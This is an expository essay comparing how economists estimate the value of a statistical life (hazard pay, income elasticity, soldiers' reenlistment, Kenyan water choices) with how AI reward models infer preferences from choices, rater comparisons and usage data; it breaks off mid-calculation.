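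In *Employer Monopsony Power Does Not Reduce the Value of a Statistical Life*, Cramer, Kniesner and Viscusi (2025) test whether monopsony, where workers have only one or a few possible employers, lowers estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL). They find that wages are lower where a few employers dominate, but extra pay for risk is higher, and so is the estimated VSL overall. This is good evidence that concentrated hiring does not lower the official figure. It also suggests that the estimate depends on what employers offer as well as on what workers want, since there is no reason to think people fear death more in towns with fewer employers. Unemployment seems to have the opposite effect, as Guo and Hammitt (2009) found that extra pay for risk in China was lower where unemployment was higher.

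The argument resumed in January 2026, when Gelman's *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* criticised a newspaper article on the EPA's decision for treating hazard pay as established. Readers cited newer studies in response, including one of fishing crews in Alaska. A commenter, apparently Dorman, replied that extra pay on those boats wouldn't be surprising, because the dangers are vivid and capable workers are scarce, but that the study didn't separate the danger of fishing in bad weather from its unpleasantness.

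The dispute is about how common hazard pay is and whether it is enough. Dorman and Boden accept that some workers get it, and that others get a little extra but would still be better off with a safer workplace. Hazard pay can be used to estimate the VSL only if it equals what workers with good alternatives would ask for. Viscusi and his colleagues have shown fairly convincingly that pay rises with risk for many American workers, but they have weaker evidence that it rises by the right amount.

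### Working out which options people had

Economists can measure how much workers mind danger by looking at who quits, even when pay doesn't compensate for the danger. Suppose that raising pay by $1,000 lowers the share of workers who quit each year by 1 percentage point, while adding 5 in 100,000 of risk raises it by 0.4 points. The added risk then has the same effect as a $400 pay cut, so workers value each 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk at $80.

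The quitting method still assumes that workers in safe and dangerous jobs have equally good chances of finding another job. If workers in dangerous jobs have worse chances, they will stay despite the danger, and the economist will again underestimate how much they mind it. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the options themselves. In 2017 Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants for call-centre work a choice between versions of the job with different pay and schedules. The average applicant would give up 20% of the wage to avoid a schedule set by the employer at short notice. Researchers could not ethically run the same experiment with a fatal risk.

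When researchers can't set the options, they can look for times when the options changed. If a factory closes and its workers take different jobs, the two choices together show more about what the workers want than the first did alone. León and Miguel had this kind of evidence because the hovercraft in Sierra Leone ran on and off.

People also overlook available options. The options a person notices and weighs are called the consideration set. Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl showed in 2021 that economists can sometimes estimate from final choices alone how often people consider their alternatives.

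Suppose that a customer's insurance plan renews automatically. With probability m she compares it with a rival, and otherwise she stays put without looking. If everyone always compared the plans, the logit rule would make price effects symmetric: raising the current plan's price by $1 would move as many people to the rival as raising the rival's price by $1 would move the other way. But a higher renewal price may also prompt people to look. Suppose it moves 1 percentage point of customers to the rival, while an equal rise in the rival's price moves only 0.4 points back. If the rival's share is 20%, the extra 0.6 points means that

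proportional rise in m = 0.6 ÷ 20 = 3% per dollar.

If everyone would look once the price got high enough, adding up these changes gives m at every price. In a laboratory experiment, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl used the approach to recover people's preferences and their chances of considering each item. The insurance version assumes that the rival's price doesn't prompt anyone to look. An advertising campaign about the rival's low prices would violate this assumption.

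### Choice-set errors in reward learning

A reward learner needs the same information about options. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both packs concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

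The robot updates its beliefs with the logit rule. For each possible reward function, it multiplies its prior belief by

exp(reward of the chosen option) ÷ sum of exp(reward) over all the options it thinks she had.

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she wants value or flashy packaging. If she wants value, the cheap pack is worth 2 and the flashy one 0. If she wants flashy packaging, these values are reversed. The robot assumes she saw both packs, in which case she would buy the flashy one with probability 12% if she wants value and 88% if she wants flashy packaging. When she buys it, the robot therefore becomes 88% sure that she likes the packaging, and after a second identical trip it is 98% sure. But she saw only the flashy pack and would have bought it in either case, so the robot should have stayed at 50%, and each identical trip increases its error.

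Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by how the robot's assumed options relate to the real ones, and by whether the best option across both sets was available to the person. They tested each kind of error in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares. A simulated person demonstrated her best available path to a goal, past squares of lava. The robot used the path to infer how she felt about lava and about taking extra steps, then planned its own path. Regret is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew her real options.

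| Class | Robot's assumed options | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real ones and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some real ones and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real ones and others | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some real ones and some others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because the robot's mistaken beliefs often led to the same path as correct beliefs would have. The high average for B3 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. Each class had only 24 runs, so the small differences among the first three rows mean little.

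In another grid, the simulated person had a more realistic blind spot. She considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a journey. All of these paths crossed lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered a path that avoided both the lava and the goal, and its regret was 0.666.

### When the errors cancel

The averages for A1 and A2 are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would demonstrate the same path from either of two choice sets, X and Y. If a robot loses 3 points by assuming Y when the real set is X, it gains 3 points by assuming X when the real set is Y. If the two mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. A wrong assumption can lead to a better result than the right one because a single demonstration is weak evidence, and a mistake may happen to move the robot's estimate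 closer to what the person values.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because real mistakes are seldom equally likely in both directions. Designers who list every path a robot could take will usually overestimate how many options a person considered. The proof also doesn't apply to the peanut example, because the shopper would have picked the cheap pack if she had seen it.

### When the robot learns the opposite

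The worst errors happen when a person picks the best of several bad options and the robot assumes that all her alternatives were better. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, she has two poor paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes her only alternatives were several shorter paths with less lava, so it concludes that she wants long paths and plenty of lava.

The same thing can happen with jobs. Suppose a worker chooses between two jobs with equal pay and risks of 9 and 10 in 100,000, and takes the first. An observer initially thinks it equally likely that each unit of risk lowers her utility by 0.5 or raises it by 0.5. If the observer knows her actual options, he becomes 62% sure that she dislikes danger. If he thinks her options had risks of 1, 2 and 9, he becomes about 99% sure that she likes it. The negative estimate for Mexican immigrants may be a real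 example of this error.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options, which makes the worst class of error less likely. That would barely help here, because the safe jobs that the worker never had would still be in the assumed set. Even if the observer adds the job with a risk of 10, it is still 97% certain of the wrong conclusion. It would be better for the robot to check the choice set with the person, which they also suggest.

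For IRL, the best remedy is often to record which options people saw. Many of the travellers in Google's route data, for example, may have considered only the routes the app displayed. A model that treats every other route as rejected will learn dislikes that the travellers don't have. Developers could avoid some of these errors by storing the displayed routes, which is far easier than finding out which jobs a worker heard about.

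### Raters with two poor drafts

In preference learning, developers know which two drafts they gave the rater, so they avoid the worst of these errors. If both letters to the landlord are bad and she picks the less bad one, the Bradley–Terry model correctly learns which she prefers. But the model depends only on the difference between the drafts' values, so it makes the same prediction for drafts worth −1 and −2 as for drafts worth 2 and 1. Developers therefore can't tell whether the chatbot wrote two good letters or should have asked the tenant for more details first.

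A "neither" button can supply this information. If "neither" has a value of zero, the logit rule gives

P(neither) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This is 67% for the two bad drafts and 9% for the two good ones. Zero now stands for the rater's idea of an acceptable letter, so developers still have to allow for differences in how strict raters are. They also need to make sure that "neither" isn't just the quickest way to finish the task.

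A tie can mean that two drafts are equally good or that they are equally bad. In 2024, Jinghong Chen and colleagues adapted direct preference optimisation to learn from ties, using older statistical models that allow for them. Training on tied pairs reduced performance with the standard method but not with theirs. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), Raphael Tang and colleagues studied websites where users compare two chatbots' answers. Draws were more common on very easy questions, and rating systems predicted results slightly better when they ignored draws when updating ratings. So a draw may show more about the question than about the chatbots, and developers should record "both good" and "both bad" separately.

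Raters can also overlook an option they are shown. Suppose a rater reads only the first draft in 40% of comparisons and picks it without looking at the second. When the drafts are equally good, the first wins 70% of the time, and the reward model learns a false advantage of 0.85 for it. Developers can remove this advantage by randomising the order, but real differences will then look too small, with a true gap of 2 appearing as about 1. Developers can estimate how often raters skip the second draft by comparing how often the same draft wins in each position, much as Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate attention from changes in price.

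### Users with no alternative

An office worker may keep using an AI assistant she dislikes because it is the only one her employer provides. Her usage records could look just like those of someone who would pick that assistant over every rival. If developers treat continued use as a sign that people like a product and train on her records, they would reinforce habits of the assistant that she only puts up with.

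Economists' method of studying what people choose when their options change also works very well for reward learning. A company can let a random group of users switch to an older model or turn off a feature, and see who does. Economists may wait years for an event that changes people's options, such as a ferry closing or a new employer arriving, but a software company can change its users' options in an afternoon. Because it controls what users can choose, it also has much less need for models of job search.

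However, a menu can include only options that somebody has already made. If every version of the assistant answers at once, switching experiments won't show that users want it to ask a question first. Raters have the same problem when one model writes both drafts. Developers can widen the choice by adding drafts from other models or from people, or by letting raters rewrite a draft themselves. Rewriting takes longer than clicking, but it adds an option the rater wants.

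## Income and the worth of a dollar

Even a worker who knows the risks and has plenty of jobs to choose from will base her choice partly on how much she needs the money. Economists can work out how much her finances matter with a simple model of a person who might die this year.

Suppose she has wealth w, a risk p of dying, and utility u(w) if she survives. She puts no value on what she leaves behind, so dying gives her zero. Her expected utility is

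(1 − p) × u(w).

If the risk falls by a small amount Δp, her expected utility rises by u(w) × Δp. If she pays Δw for this, it falls by (1 − p) × u′(w) × Δw, where u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar. The most she would pay makes the gain and the loss equal, so

VSL = Δw ÷ Δp = u(w) ÷ [(1 − p)u′(w)].

The numerator is what she would lose by dying. The denominator is the worth of a dollar to her, multiplied by the chance that she lives to spend it. A higher risk of dying therefore raises her VSL, but an annual risk of 1% raises it by only about 1%. *Extrapolating the value per statistical life between populations* (Hammitt, 2017) gives a more general formula for people who also care about what they leave to others.

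For example, let u(w) = ln(w ÷ 10,000), which makes life with $10,000 no better than death. One more dollar then adds 1 ÷ w to utility, and the VSL is w × ln(w ÷ 10,000) when p is small.

| Wealth | Utility of surviving | Utility of one more dollar | VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.69 | 0.00005 | $14,000 |
| $100,000 | 2.30 | 0.00001 | $230,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 4.61 | 0.000001 | $4.6 million |

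The millionaire's VSL is 20 times that of the person with $100,000, although both have the same utility function. In utility terms, surviving is worth twice as much to the millionaire, who can consume more while alive, and a dollar is worth a tenth as much. A money value therefore reflects both concern for safety and the worth of a dollar, and the second accounts for most of the difference here.

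Even the factor of two depends on assuming that the two people's utilities are on the same scale. If we tripled the millionaire's utility function, u and u′ would both triple, so the VSL would stay the same and we couldn't detect the change from any choice between money and risk.

### How fast the VSL rises with income

The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. In the example, using wealth in place of income, the elasticity is 2.4 at $20,000, 1.4 at $100,000 and 1.2 at $1 million. Hammitt shows that in the standard model the elasticity always exceeds a person's relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the worth of a dollar falls as wealth rises. Relative risk aversion is 1 for logarithmic utility, but financial studies often put it at 2 or more, so the VSL should rise much faster than income.

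Most estimates are lower than this. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* (2025) covers 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries and reports elasticities from 0.5 to 1.5, mostly at or slightly above 1. Masterman and Viscusi used surveys in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2018) and found an elasticity of about 1.0 in poorer countries and 0.55 in richer ones. The model may overstate the elasticity because it treats wealth as fixed, when people can earn more by working longer hours.

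Studies also get different results because they measure income differently. In a VoxEU article, Aldy and Smyth describe a simulation of 10,000 people who decide each year how much to work and save. A 10% higher wage raised their VSL by 17%, while a 10% higher labour income raised it by 6%. This is probably because some people earn little in a given year by choosing to work less, which doesn't make them much poorer over a lifetime. The two measures reproduce the high and low elasticities in earlier studies.

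Comparisons over time tend to give the highest figures. In Taiwan between 1982 and 1997, household earnings rose by 60% while the estimated VSL rose fivefold. If rising incomes caused the whole increase, the elasticity would be between about two and five (Hammitt, Liu and Liu 2022, *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*). But other changes may also have affected the estimates. Deaths at work, for instance, fell by almost half, and a worker's estimated VSL depends on which jobs are available as well as which one he picks.

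Hammitt and colleagues therefore estimated the link between wages and risk separately for each year, calculated a VSL for every worker, and related these values to household income. They found an elasticity of 0.65 to 0.91, but their method may push the estimate towards 1. Their wage equation makes the extra pay for a given risk a fixed percentage of the wage, so a worker who earns twice as much as another in the same year is automatically assigned twice the VSL.

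The elasticity matters most for countries without studies of their own, which include most of Sub-Saharan Africa, according to Redfern et al. (2024), in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*. Analysts usually take a VSL from elsewhere and multiply it by

(income here ÷ income there)^elasticity.

The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* (2025) uses a default income elasticity of 1 for the value of a statistical life (VSL), which gives a VSL of about $240,000 for Tanzania and $19.2 million for Luxembourg. An elasticity of 1.5 would lower Tanzania's figure to $127,000, and one of 0.5 would lower Luxembourg's to $12.1 million.

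### Walking for clean water in Kenya

*Spring Cleaning* (Kremer, Leino and colleagues, 2011) provides one of the few direct measurements from very poor households. It studied how far people in rural western Kenya would walk for cleaner water. A charity sealed natural springs in concrete and piped the water out, so that nobody could dirty it by dipping in a container. The charity protected the springs in random order, so the researchers could compare protected springs with those still waiting. Protection reduced faecal contamination at the spring by 66% and child diarrhoea by about a quarter.

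Most households had several water sources within reach, and some had to walk further for a protected one. Kremer and colleagues fitted a logit model to these choices and divided the weight on protection by the weight on walking time. A year of protection turned out to be worth 32.4 working days to the average household. It prevented about 3.2 cases of child diarrhoea, so each case avoided was worth

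32.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 10.1 days.

About 1.16 children die for every 1,000 cases. If protection reduces deaths in the same proportion as cases, households were giving up 8,742 working days for each child's death prevented.

To convert days into dollars, the researchers asked some people how far they would walk for a protected spring and how much they would pay for one. Their answers implied that they valued a working day at $0.088, about 7% of the local wage for farm work. At that rate, averting a child's death was worth $769, with a 95% interval of $555 to $1,281. Valuing time at a quarter of the average wage raises the figure to $2,715. Both figures are upper bounds if people also liked protected springs for other reasons, such as clearer water.

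The Kenyan figure is 35 years of work, while a VSL of $8 million is 200 years' pay for an American who earns $40,000. The American value is about 10,000 times higher in dollars but only about six times higher in years of work. The comparison is rough, since one figure is for a child's life and the other for the worker's own, but it suggests that much of the dollar gap comes from how little money it took for these Kenyan households to give up a day of their time.

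Kremer and colleagues point to income as an explanation. They cite a model by Robert Hall and Charles Jones in which the value of a year of life rises roughly with the square of consumption. The model implies a VSL of $477 to $1,603 for the area. Greenstone and Jack, in *Envirodevonomics*, ask more generally why people in polluted, poor places seem willing to pay so little for a cleaner environment. The first of their four explanations is that people on low incomes value extra income more. But Kenyan households with more assets did not walk further for protected water, although a simple version of this explanation might predict that they would. Better-off households may also value their time more, which would hide an effect of wealth.

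Parents may also have underestimated the benefit. They could easily fail to notice that a child had four bouts of diarrhoea a year instead of five. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, concludes in a summary that parents either don't understand the link between water and diarrhoea or value child health less than experts assume. It adds that anecdotal evidence suggests they do understand the link. In the study, people who knew of the link were no more likely to choose protected springs. But a mother can know that dirty water causes diarrhoea without knowing how much of it a protected spring would prevent.

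Parents may also give their children's health less weight than the children would, or ignore the benefit to neighbours who would otherwise catch the disease. León and Miguel list several more possibilities, including lack of cash, impatience, and fatalism, the belief that fate decides life's major events. Among their travellers in Sierra Leone, richer and less fatalistic people had higher VSLs, while people's views of their own life expectancy mattered far less.

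IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019) puts the VSL of low-income people in Ghana and Kenya at $38,000 to $115,000, at least 49 times the $769 estimated from the springs. Kremer and colleagues are more confident that poor households will pay little for preventive health than in the exact dollar values. That seems right, because the $769 depends on a very low value of time and on parents recognizing a link between springs and deaths that is hard to see.

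### One value for everyone

If a regulator used each person's own VSL, the same reduction in risk would count for more in a rich suburb than in a poor one. American agencies avoid this by using one VSL for everyone, partly for political reasons. In 2002 the EPA tried a lower value for older people in its analysis of an air pollution plan, and the "senior discount" caused an outcry. Oxera, an economics consultancy, expects that adjusting for income within a country would be difficult and unpopular.

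An income-based VSL is also arguably unfair. If employers' discrimination holds down someone's wages, a regulator who used an income-based VSL would give that person less protection as well. In Aldy and Smyth's simulations, white Americans' VSL was nearly double that of black Americans at its peak in middle age. Most of the gap came from wages, and giving the black participants the white participants' longevity closed less than a tenth of it.

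Whether a single value helps poorer people depends on who pays. Suppose a worker has a VSL of $4 million, and a rule lowers her risk of death by 1 in 100,000. The rule is worth $40 to her, but an agency with a single VSL of $8 million counts it as $80. If the rule raises her bills by $60, it passes the agency's test but leaves her $20 worse off by her own valuation. If the owners of the factory where she works pay instead, she gains $40, and the single value makes her more likely to get the protection. In *Mismeasuring the value of statistical life*, the philosopher Grüne-Yanoff (2009) objects more generally that an average VSL gives the rich too little safety and charges the poor for too much.

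Analysts can also adjust for income with equity weights, which multiply each person's gains and losses by the worth of a dollar to that person. With the logarithmic utility function, a dollar to the person with $100,000 counts ten times as much as a dollar to the millionaire. The poorer person's VSL of $230,000 then counts as $2.3 million, compared with the millionaire's $4.6 million.

A single VSL resembles a simple equity weight that applies only to benefits. With a weight of 2 on both benefits and costs, the worker's $40 benefit counts as $80 and her $60 bill as $120, so the rule fails, as she would want. Equity weights are more consistent because they apply to both, but they depend heavily on the assumed utility function. If the worth of a dollar fell with the square of wealth, the person with $100,000 would get a weight of 100 instead of 10. Opponents also argue that governments can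 redistribute income better through taxes and benefits than through safety rules.

The OECD leaves equity weights out of its recommendations because experts don't agree on their rationale or on how to apply them. By default, it gives each country a VSL based on national income, so the same reduction in risk counts 80 times as much in Luxembourg as in Tanzania. It allows a single value where countries decide together, as in the European Union. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega and colleagues, 2026) says analysts must also show how benefits and costs fall on different populations. Decision-makers can then see whom a policy helps without having to accept an analyst's weights.

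### Paying for safety and being paid to accept danger

Willingness to pay is the most someone would give for an improvement, and willingness to accept is the least they would accept as compensation for a loss. For small risks, the two are almost equal in the standard model. The person with $100,000 would pay $2.30 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and would need $2.30 to take on the same risk.

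For large risks, she would pay much less to remove a risk than she would need to be paid to accept it. She would pay at most about $68,000 to remove a 50% risk of death, since she has to live on what is left, but she would need $900,000 to accept the same risk. Per unit of risk, the first amount is about $137,000, below her usual VSL of $230,000, and the second is $1.8 million, well above it. The OECD describes a similar disagreement among economists over Covid-19. Hammitt argued that people would pay less per unit for large reductions in risk, so the usual VSL might overstate the cost of the deaths. Other economists argued for a higher value because people demand so much to accept a large risk.

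Even when the stakes are small, people often ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their wealth cannot explain the gap. An analyst therefore has to choose which amount to measure, and the choice depends on what people are entitled to. If residents have a right to clean air, a factory that wants to pollute it should have to offer what they would accept. If they have no such right, the relevant figure is what they would pay to stop the factory.

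Software companies face the same choice. A user who wouldn't pay $5 a month for a new feature may want $15 a month as compensation for losing it. A developer will get a lower figure for the feature's value from its sales than from the discount users would need to give it up.

### What takes the place of money in reward learning

Income affects reward learning most directly when developers learn from purchases. Suppose a student with $2,000 a month and a lawyer with $10,000 a month are considering a $20 monthly subscription to an AI assistant. If utility is the logarithm of monthly income, paying the fee lowers the student's utility by about 0.010 and the lawyer's by about 0.002. The student will therefore subscribe only if the assistant helps her at least five times as much as it would have to help the lawyer. Developers who treat subscriptions as a direct measure of benefit will underestimate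 how much the assistant helps students and will adapt it to the wishes of people who can easily afford it.

The economists' correction carries over well here. A company can vary its prices at random, estimate what each income group would pay, and multiply the result by the worth of a dollar to that group. But it still needs some information about customers' incomes, and it has to assume a utility function, as an analyst does when choosing equity weights.

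Many AI products are free, but people still spend time and effort on them. A user who rewrites half of a chatbot's letter spends ten minutes to get a better one, much as the Kenyan households gave up time for cleaner water. Time works well as a unit for measuring how much one person values different things. In the Google Maps model, for example, the number of extra minutes a traveller will drive to avoid a hill doesn't depend on income in any obvious way.

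Minutes are harder to compare across people than dollars. Losing ten minutes is a bigger sacrifice for a nurse between two shifts than for someone with a free afternoon. A company that measures an assistant's value by hours of use gives the most weight to people with the most spare time, just as measuring it by revenue gives the most weight to the rich. The company could partly correct for differences in how scarce people's time is, as it does for money, by adding short random delays and seeing which users give up. But some would leave because they were busy and others because they didn't much want the answer, so the company would still need to know something about how scarce their time is.

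Pairwise ratings have no price. A rater pays nothing to choose one draft of a letter to a landlord over another, whatever her income, so her ratings don't need to be corrected for this income effect. Weighting ratings by income would add a distortion. But without a price, developers also have no common unit for comparing how much different raters care.

### Comparing how much people care

Suppose Ana picks a formal letter over a friendly one 88% of the time, and Ben picks the friendly one 73% of the time. Under the logit rule, Ana's gap is 2 in favour of the formal letter and Ben's is 1 in favour of the friendly one. If developers add the gaps, the formal letter wins by 1.

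Those gaps are measured relative to each person's hidden variation, the scale σ in the choice model. Suppose that, in some common unit of concern, σ is 0.5 for Ana and 2 for Ben. Multiplying by σ gives Ana a true gap of 1 and Ben a true gap of 2, so the friendly letter should win. Ana's measured gap is larger only because her choices are more consistent. The verdicts would be exactly the same if she did care more than Ben, so collecting more of them would not show which explanation is right.

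Scores out of ten may not be comparable between raters, because Ana's 9 may mean the same as Ben's 7. Asking what each would pay gives a common unit, but the answers again depend on income. Developers could instead give every rater 100 points to spread over a set of comparisons. This would show which comparisons matter most to each rater, but it would treat everyone's total concern as equal, even if one rater cared deeply about the whole set and another hardly at all.

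Economists and developers of reward models both need an ethical assumption before they can add up people's preferences. An economist who adds dollars without weights treats a dollar as equally important whoever receives it. A developer who counts every verdict once treats each comparison as equally important to every rater. How to combine the preferences of raters who want different things is a separate question. Both assumptions may be reasonable, but they don't come from the choice data.

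Grüne-Yanoff argues that averaging people's values requires their explicit consent, and that without it an unweighted average is "just a technical default". Citizens can at least vote out a government whose safety rules they dislike, but raters usually have no comparable say in how a company combines their judgments.

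## People who differ and how they sort

Among workers with the same income, beliefs and job offers, some may barely mind danger while others would give up a lot of pay to avoid it. They also end up in different jobs, so an economist who compares a roofer's pay with a clerk's is comparing different attitudes to danger as well as different risks.

Thaler and Rosen (1976), in *The Value of Saving a Life*, explained how workers who differ in how much they mind danger sort into jobs. Employers differ too, because making work safe costs a logging firm more than it costs an office. The workers who mind danger least therefore end up with the employers for whom safety is most expensive.

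Suppose the market pays $80 for each extra 1 in 100,000 of yearly risk, and three workers each want more pay for the next unit as their risk (p) rises. Each takes on more risk until they would need exactly $80 to accept another unit.

| Worker | Extra pay wanted per unit of risk | Chosen risk | VSL at chosen risk | VSL at a risk of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $80 × p | 1 | $8 million | $40 million |
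| Average | $16 × p | 5 | $8 million | $8 million |
| Tolerant | $8 × p | 10 | $8 million | $4 million |

A wage study fits a straight line to these choices and reports a VSL of $8 million for everybody. The line joins different people's choices and is not any one person's indifference curve, the combinations of pay and risk that the person likes equally well. The workers appear to have the same VSL only because each has moved to the job where the rate at which they trade pay for risk matches the market's. At a risk of 5, the cautious worker's VSL is ten times the tolerant worker's.

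The $8 million is still right for a small change in everyone's current risk, but it can be badly wrong for a large one. If the cautious worker's risk rises from 1 to 5, the pay she wants per unit climbs from $80 to $400. In total she needs

80 × (5² − 1²) ÷ 2 = $960,

while the market line suggests $320. Or suppose a regulator bans jobs with a risk above 5. The tolerant worker moves from 10 to 5 and loses $400 in pay, but the added safety is worth only $300 to him.

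To recover the curves, an economist has to see how one kind of person responds to different prices for risk, but wage data usually show each worker at a single point. Sherwin Rosen proposed a statistical solution to this problem in 1974. According to Greenberg and colleagues, economists agree that nobody has found a labour market where the solution's assumptions hold.

### Soldiers deciding whether to stay

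Greenberg and colleagues instead used US Army records, in which similar people faced very different combinations of money and danger. They studied 429,375 soldiers who reached the end of their first term between 2002 and 2010, of whom 45% reenlisted. The Army offered lump-sum bonuses to fill gaps in particular occupations and announced changes to them more than 90 times, at irregular intervals. Commanders could not adjust a bonus for an individual. The bonus for a combat engineer reenlisting for four years ranged from nothing to $18,600.

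The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan changed the risks over the same period. Between 2002 and 2007, the expected death rate over a four-year term rose from 3.5 to 24.6 per 1,000 for infantrymen, and from 2.0 to 4.9 for vehicle mechanics. Greenberg and colleagues compared soldiers in the same occupation at different dates. Their strictest comparison was among soldiers who had joined the same occupation in the same year for the same length of time.

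In their logit model, an extra $1,000 raised the chance of reenlisting by 0.46 percentage points, and one more expected death per 1,000 lowered it by 0.26 points. The bonus that would offset that extra risk is therefore

$1,000 × 0.26 ÷ 0.46 ≈ $565,

which gives a VSL of about $565,000. Without rounding the two effects, Greenberg and colleagues get $575,000, with a 95% interval from $379,000 to $771,000. Their other versions mostly give $500,000 to $900,000, which is less than a tenth of the usual estimate for American workers.

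These were young volunteers earning about $30,000 a year, so nobody should apply the figure to the general public. It probably also includes the value they placed on avoiding wounds, because injury rates and death rates moved almost together. On the other hand, some soldiers want to see combat, which could make them look less worried about dying than they were. Greenberg and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for how often each occupation was deployed.

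They then let the effects of money and risk vary with the levels of each, which gave indifference curves for three groups. The slope of each curve at a given level of risk is the VSL at that level.

| Deaths per 1,000 over four years | Men in combat jobs | Men in other jobs | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180,000 | $717,000 | $789,000 |
| 3 | $361,000 | $1.22 million | $940,000 |
| 8 | $370,000 | $2.81 million | $2.14 million |
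| 24 | $2.02 million | outside the data | outside the data |

At a risk of 8 deaths per 1,000, men in other jobs wanted more than seven times as much for extra risk as men in combat jobs. Their average value of a statistical life (VSL) was only about 2.3 times as high, at $1.01 million compared with $438,000. Men in combat jobs faced more danger, which raised their average VSL, so the averages understate the difference in the groups' taste for risk.

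The curves bend upward partly because of an assumption. When Greenberg and colleagues left the curves unconstrained, the curves wobbled wherever data were scarce, so the researchers required each extra unit of risk to matter at least as much as the one before. Only about 2% of men in combat jobs faced a risk of 24, and the interval at that risk runs from $983,000 to $3.9 million. The evidence for sorting is firmer. At 3 deaths per 1,000, close to the average for men in other jobs, the two groups of men still differ by a factor of more than three.

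Ignoring these differences would have led the Army to underestimate what the wars cost its soldiers. Greenberg and colleagues used the three sets of curves to estimate the average soldier's loss from the added danger at $8,500. A single VSL of $575,000 gives $5,100, which is 40% less.

Their example of body armour is more troubling. In 2005 the Army began issuing improved armour that cost $760 a set and cut deaths by about 15%. A male truck driver faced a risk of 7.8 per 1,000 and had a VSL of about $2.73 million, so the armour was worth

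0.0078 × 0.15 × $2,730,000 ≈ $3,194

to him. An infantryman faced a higher risk, 11.3 per 1,000, but his VSL was about $428,000, so the armour was worth only $725. Greenberg and colleagues conclude that the best policy that year was to give the armour to truck drivers and pay the infantry larger bonuses.

Yet a thousand sets would prevent about 1.7 deaths in the infantry and 1.2 among truck drivers. An army that followed the calculation would save fewer lives with the same equipment, because the infantry had attracted men who asked for less. Each soldier might make the same choice with his own money, but that is a weak reason to give the infantry less protection.

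### How the VSL changes with age

*Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects* (2008) estimates separate wage regressions by age. In 2000, the VSL was $3.7 million for American workers aged 18 to 24, $9.7 million for those aged 35 to 44, and $3.4 million for those aged 55 to 62. Data from a single year mix the effect of age with the effect of being born in a different decade. After correcting for this, the VSL varies less with age and peaks at $7.8 million at age 46.

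*Valuing Statistical Life Using Seniors' Medical Spending*, by Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha, compares how much people aged 67 to 97 spend on medical care with how much that spending improves their survival. The average VSL is below $1 million and falls with age. Some of the gap between this figure and the higher wage-based estimates may come from the difference in method. Sorting could also exaggerate how much VSL falls with age among workers, since a 60-year-old who still does dangerous work may mind danger less than former colleagues who left.

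If people valued each remaining year of life equally, the VSL would be highest in youth, but in the wage estimates it is not. Viscusi therefore argues that a higher VSL for children would be inconsistent with revealed preference. But children don't choose jobs, so wage studies provide little evidence of what their safety is worth. Viscusi also calls various discounts for older people arbitrary.

### Building differences into the choice model

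Economists have two usual ways to put such differences into the logit model. One is the mixed logit that León and Miguel used, also called a random coefficients model. Once the analyst has picked a shape for the distribution of people's weights, the data determine its average and spread. The other is a latent class model, in which people belong to a few hidden types, each with its own weights. Either way, the share of people who choose option k is an average of logit probabilities:

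P(k) = Σ (share of people with weights w) × P(k | w),

with an integral in place of the sum when the weights vary continuously.

One choice per person reveals little about how people's preferences differ. Suppose half of a group picks one job and half picks another. Everyone may be indifferent between the jobs, or half may prefer the first by 2 units and half the second by 2 units. If each person chooses again under new hidden influences, people will repeat their choice 50% of the time in the first case and 79% in the second. Repeated choices helped León and Miguel in the same way, since their travellers in Sierra Leone reported about three trips each.

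Using random coefficients raises the estimated VSL in the Army data from $575,000 to $769,000. Greenberg and colleagues also used a machine learning method that groups soldiers by their recorded traits, and the estimates for the middle half of soldiers ranged from $450,000 to $1.41 million. About 11% had a negative estimated VSL, mostly because they seemed more likely to stay when more soldiers were dying. A few may have liked the danger, but for many, estimation error is a likelier explanation.

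Latent classes are harder to find in pairwise comparisons. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes a proof that comparisons among five or more items almost always determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models if the data cover every pair. The proof assumes exactly two types. When raters may differ in any way, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the types and that developers need rankings of three or more answers.

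Types that mostly agree are especially hard to separate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits mixtures to the choices of language models. In its simulations, the method failed when there were many types with similar scores. Raters may well form similar types too, since nearly all of them dislike spelling mistakes but they disagree about things like tone.

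### What pooling does to a reward model

Developers usually skip this step and fit one reward function to everyone's verdicts. Suppose letter A to the landlord is in legal English and letter B makes the same points in plain words. Of the raters, 60% prefer A by 3 units. The other 40% struggle with legal English and prefer B by 10. If a unit means the same for everyone, average utility favours B, because A's average advantage is

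0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2.

The verdicts favour A. Raters in the first group pick A 95.3% of the time, and those in the second almost never do, so A wins

0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 57%

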